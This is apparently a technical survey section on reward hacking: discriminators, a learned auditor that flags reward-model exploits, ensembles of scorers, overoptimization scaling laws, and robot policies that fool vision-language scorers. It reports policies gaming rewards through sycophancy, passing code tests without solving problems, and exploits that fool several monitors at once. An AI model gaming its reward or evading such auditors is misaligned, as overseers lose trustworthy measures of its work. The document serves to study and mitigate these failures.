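### A scorer trained once and a scorer that keeps learning

*FAIL* (Flow Matching Adversarial Imitation Learning; Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It trains its policy, the generator FLUX.1-dev, to imitate 13,000 reference pictures from Google's Nano Banana Pro, one per prompt, which it treats as an expert's work. The main discriminator is a small multimodal language model that sees both the prompt and the picture, so it can penalise a beautiful picture that doesn't match the prompt.

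They also trained an ordinary scorer to tell the expert's pictures from the policy's, froze it, and used it as the reward. UniGenBench measures how well pictures follow prompts.

| Training | Steps | UniGenBench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.84 | 8.71 |
| Supervised imitation | – | 58.22 | 9.28 |
| Frozen scorer, reward gradient | 50 | 59.76 | 10.18 |
| Frozen scorer, reward gradient | 400 | 57.97 | 8.90 |
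| Learning discriminator, reward gradient | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| Learning discriminator, reward gradient | 800 | 63.38 | 11.17 |
| Learning discriminator, scores only | 400 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

Both measures fell after step 50 with the frozen scorer, even as the training reward kept rising, but were still improving at step 800 with the learning discriminator. The expert pictures were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that continued learning helps, although all the measures are automatic.

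Ma and colleagues also added the discriminator to a frozen HPSv3 reward. When they trained with reward gradients, adding it raised UniGenBench from 58.50 to 60.88 and HPSv3 from 12.21 to 12.94. When they trained with scores only, it raised UniGenBench from 61.27 to 64.27 but lowered HPSv3 from 12.56 to 11.75. They describe training on the HPSv3 gradient alone as reward hacking, but that run's UniGenBench score was still well above the untrained generator's, so the evidence for a decline depends on comparing it with the discriminator runs.

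### Instability, references and artifacts

This kind of adversarial training is known to be unstable because each network's target changes as the other learns. FAIL's score-only version improved fastest but collapsed after about 450 steps, while the reward-gradient version kept improving up to step 2,000. If gradient access were the main danger, one would expect the opposite. To steady the training, Ma and colleagues first had the policy imitate the expert, then trained the discriminator alone for 25 steps, and later mixed expert pictures into the policy's updates.

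The references also determine what counts as good, so whatever they have in common gets rewarded, including their faults. Switching the DINO discriminator's references to anime or science fiction changed the policy's style to match. The number of references mattered less, since 200 gave about the same DINO similarity as 1,000. Ma and colleagues warn that FAIL will copy any bias or harmful content in its references.

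A discriminator can also learn a difference unrelated to image quality. In both projects, the references came from a different generator than the policy, and each generator may leave faint traces in its pixels. If those traces are the easiest way to tell the references from the policy's images, the policy earns reward for copying the references' traces, whether or not its images improve. Neither project tested for this directly.

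FAIL hints at a related problem. With reward gradients, training against a DINOv3 discriminator gave a UniGenBench score of only 60.65, compared with 62.17 for the language-model discriminator and 62.70 for one built from FLUX itself. Ma and colleagues suggest that the smaller DINO model's gradients are easier to hack, but also note that it can't process the prompt. When training used only scores, the three discriminators performed about equally well, which they attribute to the policy being unable to use gradients to exploit a discriminator's particular weaknesses.

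### An auditor for a frozen scorer

Retraining changes the scorer's judgments on all pictures, including those it already judged well. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the scorer frozen and train a second network to recognise when something is exploiting the scorer. Their experiments use a reward model that scores language models' written answers.

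In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to get high rewards without being caught. Its reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y)+\lambda\log A(h)$$

with a KL penalty on top. Here $h$ is the reward model's internal activation just before it produces the score, and $A(h)$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. The Auditor learns from answers that people preferred and from suspicious Hacker answers. An answer is suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred one while its activation differs from the rejected answer's in a direction unlike the one that leads to the preferred answer.

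In the second stage, a new policy trains on the gated reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R(x,y)\,A(h)^\gamma$$

On a test set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so its score alone could hardly separate them. The Auditor gave genuine answers an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. At those averages, with $\gamma=2$, a reward of 0.9 would fall to about 0.71 for a genuine answer and 0.04 for an exploit.

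Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's answers, which allows a comparison between the two uses of the same attacks. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, and gaming means passing programming tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|
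| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Original reward | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained once | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The Auditor is frozen in the second stage, and the policy can raise its gated reward by fooling the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can resist such attempts because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it. That protection may not extend to unfamiliar exploits. Auditors trained on sycophancy or on overlong answers were only slightly better than chance at detecting gamed code.

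An image version would read the activations of a scorer such as PickScore, but it would need changes. Beigi and colleagues checked their genuine examples against task-specific measures of success, which are harder to find for pictures. The gate also works only with positive rewards. ImageReward scores are often negative, and multiplying a negative score by a number close to zero would raise the reward for the pictures the Auditor flags.

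## What an ensemble of scorers prevents and what it misses

A designer can reward the policy on the average or minimum score from several scorers meant to measure the same thing, instead of repairing or guarding a single scorer. Such an *ensemble* can help because different scorers make different mistakes. If one scorer wrongly gives a bad picture 0.36 and four others give it a fair 0.30, the average is 0.312, so the exploit raises the reward by only 0.012 instead of 0.06. This protection is limited by how much the scorers' mistakes differ.

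### How much averaging can remove

A scorer's error $e_i$ on a picture is its score minus the score the picture deserves. Suppose $n$ scorers have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error then contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

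The table gives the share of one scorer's error variance that remains after averaging.

| Correlation | 2 scorers | 5 scorers | 20 scorers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

If the correlation between scorers is 0.6, averaging five of them leaves 0.68 of a single scorer's variance, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.6. Going from five scorers to twenty quadruples the compute needed for scoring and removes only another 0.06.

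If the scorers' errors are positively correlated, we can split each error into a shared part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and a private part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging shrinks only the private parts. With five scorers and a correlation of 0.6, the shared part makes up 0.60/0.68, or 88%, of the remaining variance. If the errors are normally distributed and the ensemble overrates a picture by 1 point, we would expect a sixth scorer of the same kind to overrate it by 0.88 points.

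This matters more in training than the variance alone suggests, because training selects pictures by their scores. In the earlier example of KL-penalised training with $\beta=0.01$, an undeserved 0.06 from a single scorer multiplied an exploit's odds by $e^6$, or about 400. If the exploit fools only one of five scorers, it adds 0.012 to the average and multiplies the odds by 3.3. If it fools all five, the factor is still 400. Training therefore favours exploits that the scorers share. A weaker penalty can also undo the benefit of averaging, since lowering $\beta$ to 0.002 brings the factor for the one-scorer exploit back to 400.

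Using the lowest score in the ensemble as the reward blocks any exploit that doesn't fool every scorer, but it gives less protection when the scorers share errors. Suppose each of five scorers overrates 1% of the starting model's pictures. If their errors were independent, all five would overrate the same picture once in ten billion pictures, but if half of each scorer's errors are common to all five, this happens once in 200.

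### Ensembles of reward models for text

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of this limit in practice, using reward models that score written answers. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same task data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

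On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they predicted people's choices between summaries with 71.4% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the models had to pick the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run also rated each other's picks more highly than models from other runs did. So models share fewer errors when their pretraining runs differ, even if only in random seed, than when they are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

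A *pretrain ensemble* had five reward models, each from a different pretraining run, and a *finetune ensemble* had five that differed only in fine-tuning. The comparison below uses best-of-$n$ selection, which draws several summaries from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It measures how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy.

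| Reward | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, average score | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, average score | 90.0% |

How the scores were combined mattered less. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the average, the median, the minimum, and the average minus the standard deviation, which lowers the reward when the members disagree. The average was usually the best or close to it, though the cautious rules did slightly better for smaller models on the summarization task. They found the minimum inferior overall.

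The median and minimum also need scores on a common scale. Preference data determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so each reward model may add its own constant to the scores for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues handled this by adding a training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The mismatch is more obvious with image scorers. PickScore typically gives about 22 and an unscaled HPS about 0.3, so the minimum of the raw scores would be the HPS score.

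Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ did, and during reinforcement learning the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models, often with finetune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only at the smallest size. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, showed more reward hacking.

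Several exploits survived in the pretrain ensembles:

- On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data, for preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage they had in common with the original post (allowing for gaps) also doubled.
- When the reward was factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong.

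The members of each ensemble showed the same tendencies when used alone, so no combining rule had any disagreement to use. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members trained on the same data tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers. Far from the data, where strong optimisation pressure pushes a policy, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### More scorers with the same bias

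Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The theorem assumes that the scorers are independent draws from some distribution, such as repeated training runs of one recipe. Let $\bar r$ be the expected score under that distribution and $R_n$ the average of $n$ scorers. The expected gap in true reward between the ideal KL-penalised policies for $R_n$ and $\bar r$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

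If the scorers are unbiased, $\bar r$ equals the true reward $r^\star$, and a large enough ensemble gets arbitrarily close to the best possible result. Halving the bound on the remaining gap takes four times as many scorers. If the scorers share a bias, the ensemble converges just as reliably on the policy that is optimal for the biased score.

The constant in front of $1/\sqrt n$ can be enormous. The proof bounds the difference in true reward between policies trained on two scorers $r$ and $s$ by

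$$C_\beta\;\text{sd}(r^\star)\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r(x)-s(x))^2\big]},\qquad C_\beta\le\frac{e^{2M/\beta}}{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute score either can give. With $M=1$, the limit on $C_\beta$ is 7.4 for $\beta=1$ and almost 5 billion for $\beta=0.1$. A large constant is hard to avoid because the square root measures disagreement on the starting model's outputs. An exploit that turns up once in a million outputs and earns an undeserved point adds only 0.001 to it, yet with a small $\beta$ it can take over the trained policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

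Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ran such a test with evaluators that differed in much more than a random seed. They trained a policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, to solve the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The reward was the log-probability of "Yes" when a language model was asked "Is the answer correct?" With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to what training on the true answers achieved. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

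They then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward rose. Averaging log-probabilities is already a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 100% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 32%. The reward kept rising, so the policy must have found wording that worked on most of the evaluators.

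Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's question for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

An ensemble can also be merged into a single network. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) made eight copies of certain layers in a fine-tuned language model and trained the enlarged model as a reward model on preference data, so that the copies could specialise. It then took a weighted average of the copies. When a small language model was trained with the merged reward model, a larger reward model generally scored it higher during training than policies trained with ensembles of four, whether those used the average, the minimum or a penalty for disagreement. Its score still fell after reaching a peak. The larger reward model had learned from the same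 preference data as the reward models used in training, so it may have missed errors they all shared.

### Do image scorers share their exploits?

Ensembles of image scorers often resemble the finetune ensembles, since HPS, PickScore, the LAION aesthetic predictor and part of DreamSim all build on CLIP models. But their training data differ, so they should disagree more than five models fine-tuned on the same dataset. Research on whether adversarial images *transfer*, meaning that an image built to fool one encoder also fools another, indirectly shows how much the scorers share.

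Attacks transfer well between models in the CLIP family. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that attacks built on one CLIP encoder also work on systems derived from CLIP that use a different image-encoder architecture. Attacks built on encoders of the same architecture but trained to classify images transferred much less, which suggests that the shared weakness comes from how CLIP is trained. Adding a new output layer also gives little protection. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) fooled a CLIP-based detector of AI-generated images every time with an attack that used the frozen encoder but not the layers the detector adds on top.

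Transfer is usually weaker between families. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports that attacks on multimodal language models transferred well among models with CLIP-based encoders but only to a limited extent between groups of encoders, even though all the models used the same language model. *IOI* (2024) tested eight attack methods on three image-quality scorers with different architectures and found that all eight transferred poorly. It suggests that classifiers all rely on the region containing the object, while quality scorers may each rely on different parts of the picture.

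These results favour combining scorers from different families, such as CLIP and DINO, over adding a third relative of CLIP. But they come mostly from very faint changes, and a policy can alter the entire image. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested four encoders that learn from images without captions and found limited transfer between them when the changes were almost invisible. Transfer increased greatly when the attack methods were stronger and the changes had about six times the squared error.

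Most transfer experiments also ask whether an exploit of one scorer happens to work on another. A policy trained on an ensemble gets rewarded for fooling all of them, and attackers already use ensembles in this way to find images that transfer. Huang and colleagues, whose faint universal pattern disrupted nine unseen CLIP-type encoders, varied the number of encoders available to the search:

| Encoders available to the search | Average loss of accuracy on the nine unseen encoders |
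|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

At each step, the search mostly chose encoders that the pattern had not yet fooled well. A reward based on the minimum score has a similar effect, since the policy gains only by raising whichever score is lowest. As the number of encoders grew, the pattern became easier for people to see. It looked like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering.

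The pattern also affected multimodal language models that contain CLIP-type encoders. When the search used 64 encoders, the pattern cut a standard measure of caption quality by 30% for LLaVA and 64% for BLIP-2, so using such a model as an extra judge doesn't necessarily add an independent check. As noted earlier, though, these patterns disrupt an encoder and do not raise a chosen score. *SEGA* (2025) found the same advantage for ensembles in attacks on image-quality scorers, where most other methods transferred poorly.

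DreamSim combines encoders from two families, yet in tests by Croce and colleagues, a faint attack on the whole combination reversed nearly all its correct answers. *LipSim* (2023) had already shown that DreamSim was vulnerable. Combining encoders can make an accidental exploit less likely, but it doesn't make the combination hard to attack.

For broad exploits, the encoder family may matter less than which features the scorers learned to reward. If people in several preference datasets tended to choose vivid pictures, scorers with unrelated encoders could all overrate lurid colour.

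### Disagreement as a warning

Some exploits raise one image score while lowering another, even when the two scorers are related. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on the CLIP score alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8%. HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, but the fine-tuning evidently gave it some different errors. At step 200, however, the drop in HPS was too small to be much of a warning. It was less than 0.1%, although the CLIP score was already up by 3.4%.

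A designer can use this disagreement without adding the other scorers to the reward. He and colleagues, for instance, train on one scorer and use ImageReward and the aesthetic score only to decide which pictures get the KL penalty. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.70, which is 0.95 minus the average of 0.20 and 0.30. A picture that exploits flaws in all three scorers and ranks first on each gets a score of 0, so it is not penalized.

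The table shows their results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. PickScore and HPSv3 played no part in training.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Before training | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| | None | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 |
| | On all pictures | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 |
| | On suspicious pictures | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 |
| Detector checks | Before training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
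| | None | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 |
| | On all pictures | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
| | On suspicious pictures | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty nearly matched the unpenalised runs on the task and kept most of the quality, although HPSv3 still ended below its starting value with the detector reward. He and colleagues also trained on a weighted sum of text recognition (0.8), the aesthetic score (0.1) and ImageReward (0.1), and the text score rose much more slowly.

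It is unclear how much of this comes from the disagreement signal. The full method also rewards variety within each group of pictures, and without that part HPSv3 was 9.22 for text recognition and 8.61 for detector checks. The method also updates the reference model and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Leaving out the division alone raised HPSv3 slightly, from 8.11 to 8.32 and from 6.73 to 6.91. No run in the comparison penalised a random tenth of the pictures, which would show whether it matters which ones get the penalty. The method did less well when Zheng and colleagues tried it on another generator.

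### Pareto-guided training

Ba and colleagues use several scorers without fixing a weight for each. One picture *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The pictures that no other picture dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. Their training has three stages:

1. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures per prompt, and the frontier of these pictures becomes the target for that prompt.
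2. During training, the policy's dominated pictures are matched to points on the frontier so as to keep the total squared distance between their scores small, a calculation called optimal transport. Reward gradients then move each picture's scores towards its match. GPT-4o checks the pictures at intervals, and if one scorer's influence starts to spoil them, training drops that scorer and returns to an earlier checkpoint.
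3. With the remaining scorers, the policy's own best current pictures become the targets.

Ba and colleagues blame reward hacking partly on training that uses one target score for all prompts, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. But in the loss they criticise, $C-\sum_k w_kR_k$, the target $C$ is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. Their method more likely helps by giving training a stopping point, since a picture already on the frontier has no better target to move towards. This is similar to the threshold in *LeapAlign*, but set separately for each prompt.

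The ensemble started with four scorers: CLIP, HPS, and two newer preference scorers called ICT and HP. GPT-4o removed CLIP and HPS, so the last stage used only ICT and HP. The table shows how often the trained model's picture beat the untrained model's on both ICT and HP, how often it won on all four scorers, and how often it lost on all four.

| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
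|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 23.8% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HP only | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum of all four (2:3:2:3) | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Pareto-guided | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 25% of pictures would improve on any given pair of scores and 6.25% on all four. By that standard, the CLIP-only run did little to improve ICT and HP together. The Pareto-guided run did much better, but only 17% of its pictures improved on all four scores, and more than half scored lower on CLIP than the untrained model's pictures.

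Ba and colleagues propose using these joint rates to detect reward hacking, since an exploit of one scorer should lower another's score. The rates work for exploits that score well on some scorers and poorly on others. A picture that fools all four counts as a joint success, so a high rate can't rule out a weakness that all four share.

Ten people also compared the pictures. They preferred the Pareto-guided model to the untrained one 76.3% of the time, to the weighted-sum model 79.6% and to the HP-only model 61.3%. The study used 300 prompts, but all the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 93, which would make the standard error about 5 points. On that basis, the 61.3% preference over the HP-only model is only a little more than two standard errors above an even split.

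## Judges kept out of training

Every scorer in an ensemble is part of the reward, so training favours outputs that fool all of them. A held-out judge evaluates the policy without influencing its training. It can be a person, a simulator that records what happened, or another network. Such a judge still makes mistakes, but training doesn't push the policy towards them in particular. If the training reward keeps rising after the judge's score levels off, more training is probably not improving the policy.

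### Gold-model curves

The best-known measurements of this turning point come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score, which they treated as the true score.

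One of their methods was best-of-$n$ selection, with $n$ answers per prompt. Its distance from the starting policy depends only on $n$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where $a$ is the gain per unit of distance at the start and $b$ measures how quickly the gain erodes. The curve peaks at $d=a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.1$, the peak is at $d=5$ with a gain of 2.5, and at $d=10$ the gain is back to zero.

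| Answers per prompt | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 |

With these values, nobody would ever reach the peak by best-of-$n$. Smaller proxies have a larger $b$, which brings the peak closer. With $b=0.25$, it is at $d=2$, or about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

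A different formula, $R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$, fitted reinforcement learning better. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting policy for the same gain, so a safe KL distance for one method is a poor guide to the safe distance for another. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

A growing gap between the two scores is less worrying than a fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

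$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)}+\text{Var(noise)}}$$

points of gold score. If the variances are equal, this is half a point. The gap keeps widening, but the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues did see it fall, and they mainly blame answers unlike any the proxy had trained on.

### What later work changed

Optimizing an imperfect proxy can make true reward rise and then fall, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possibilities: true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The proxy's errors also do harm only if they affect the ranking of outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount, which does no harm under best-of-$n$.

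Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the proxy helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

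$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 8.0 to 12.6, which by this formula supports a KL budget 1.6 times as large and a gain about 25% larger. For the smallest proxy, a plain $\log M$ fitted the peaks almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers, and left tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

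A gold model is still a reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that its errors may correlate with the proxy's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) instead measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) checked responses against the correct answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems, and found that accuracy under ordinary best-of-$n$ again rose and then fell as $n$ grew.

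### Agents trained on CLIP in simulators

A simulator can play the same role for visual rewards, because it tracks the position of every object while the scorer receives only rendered images. Some tasks, such as striking a pose, have no simple formula for success, so a person has to judge the result.

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid using the CLIP score between the rendered scene and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" as the reward. One of the researchers then watched 100 attempts per task and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

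| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

The humanoid may be unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. The other two poses look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish them from it. If so, the policy could earn nearly the full reward by standing normally.

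With the largest public CLIP model as the scorer, the policy learned to kneel in 100% of attempts. It never did with three smaller models, including OpenCLIP-H, from which HPSv2 and PickScore descend. On a fixed set of labelled images, agreement with human labels improved smoothly with model size, so that test did not predict the jump from 0% to 100%. Even with the largest model, the policy succeeded at kneeling only 36% of the time when the simulator used its original, less realistic colours and camera.

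A success rate of zero can mean either that the policy exploited the scorer or that it learned nothing from it. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) logged both the CLIP reward and the true reward throughout training. Their agents had to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, or open apps on a simulated Android phone. The CLIP reward was 1 if CLIP gave the goal a high enough probability compared with other goals, and 0 otherwise.

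The true reward stayed below the CLIP reward, but the two rose together. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, and across scorers from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger ones produced better agents. The reward design may have helped prevent hacking, because an episode ended as soon as the agent earned a reward of 1, so it couldn't collect more by making the image look more like the goal.

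Together, the two studies show that a policy can learn real skills from a frozen CLIP model. They are weaker evidence that this stays safe under longer training, and Rocamonde and colleagues recommend independent monitoring.

### Robots that appear to succeed

Later results on robot arms are less encouraging. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried the method of Rocamonde and colleagues on ten simulated tasks, using LIV, an image-language model built for robotics. A policy trained only on LIV's score solved none of them. A policy rewarded only for true success succeeded 37% of the time on average, and adding the LIV score to the reward lowered this to 28%. In a door-opening task, the arm moved to where it would have been after opening the door, without touching the handle.

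Newer multimodal models make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes real robot trials scored by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 when the robot was still holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it there, and 2 out of 5 when the robot had opened the drawer as required.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) shows how such errors can affect training. In a task where a robot had to fit a nut onto a peg, the frozen scorer often scored the attempt as a success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

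False successes do more damage than missed successes because the policy can learn to repeat them, while a missed success mostly slows learning. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore used a few demonstrations to rewrite the scorer's instructions, weighting failure detection 100 times as heavily as success detection, and the policies then learned better. *VLAW* (2026) reduced false successes by counting an attempt as successful only if the scorer gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

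In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared scorers on 40 tasks, with policies that started from random movements. For each task, they recorded true success and *perceived success*, the highest progress the scorer reported. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the scorer scored the failure correctly but gave the policy too little to learn from.

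Policies trained on GPT-5's scores reached 50% true success on 7 tasks, and those trained on Gemini's did so on 5. Both sets of policies failed mainly through reward hacking. Policies trained on scores from SOLE-R1, a model that Schroeder and colleagues trained to track progress in robot videos, reached 50% on 24 tasks, and their failures were more often of the second kind. A version of SOLE-R1 trained only on expert demonstrations led to substantially more reward hacking because it gave too much credit to scenes that merely looked close to the goal.

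### When true success rises too

A held-out measure of success can also miss a problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. They compared rewards from two vision-language scorers, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, with a reward for true completion. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

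| Reward in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered scenes | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A designer who tracked only the success rate would have approved the Robometer policy. Robometer's accuracy also looked good, since it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it scored successes above wrong-drawer attempts, which made up 17% of the failures, only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Against the other failures it was right about 91% of the time, which kept the overall average high ($0.17\times0.54+0.83\times0.91\approx0.85$).

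The formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy explains why successes and wrong-drawer attempts both became more common. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the overall average was 0.32 because most attempts achieved little. Training therefore replaced those low-reward attempts with more of both outcomes.

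This allows a check before training. The designer runs the starting policy, labels its attempts by outcome, and compares the average reward for each outcome. Luo and colleagues needed at most 512 labelled attempts, while a single training run involved 5,040. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In one stacking task, they correctly predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts.

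They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator moves every object not mentioned in the instruction back to its starting position and renders the scene again for Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, because the new images show that drawer unmoved.

### How a held-out judge loses its independence

In the drawer task, RoboReward-8B would have been a poor check on Robometer. It gave successes and wrong-drawer attempts the same average score, 0.95, compared with 0.79 over all attempts. Its average would therefore have risen as the Robometer policy opened more drawers, whether right or wrong. Image scorers can also miss the same errors as each other. Hong and colleagues call malformed objects a "universal blind spot" of the rewards they tested, and a judge with that blind spot would miss defects such as twisted chair legs.

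Sometimes two judges have an obvious common origin. *DiT-Reward* learned from the same mixture of preference data as HPSv3, so both may reflect the annotators' tastes although their architectures differ. *UniGenBench++* (2025) offers an evaluation model trained to imitate the verdicts of a larger proprietary one, so agreement between those two is little more evidence than a single verdict. Even unrelated networks can measure the same wrong thing, as the second depth estimator in the *LoGo* experiments did when it compared colours that blur makes easier to match.

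"Held-out" can also refer only to the prompts. *DualHeads* (2026) reports that giving its text-recognition reward more weight also raised that reward on held-out prompts. At the highest weight, the text tended to dominate the picture, often as a bold sign or sticker. Testing on new prompts can show whether the policy learned something general, but the same scorer will reward the same exploit on them.

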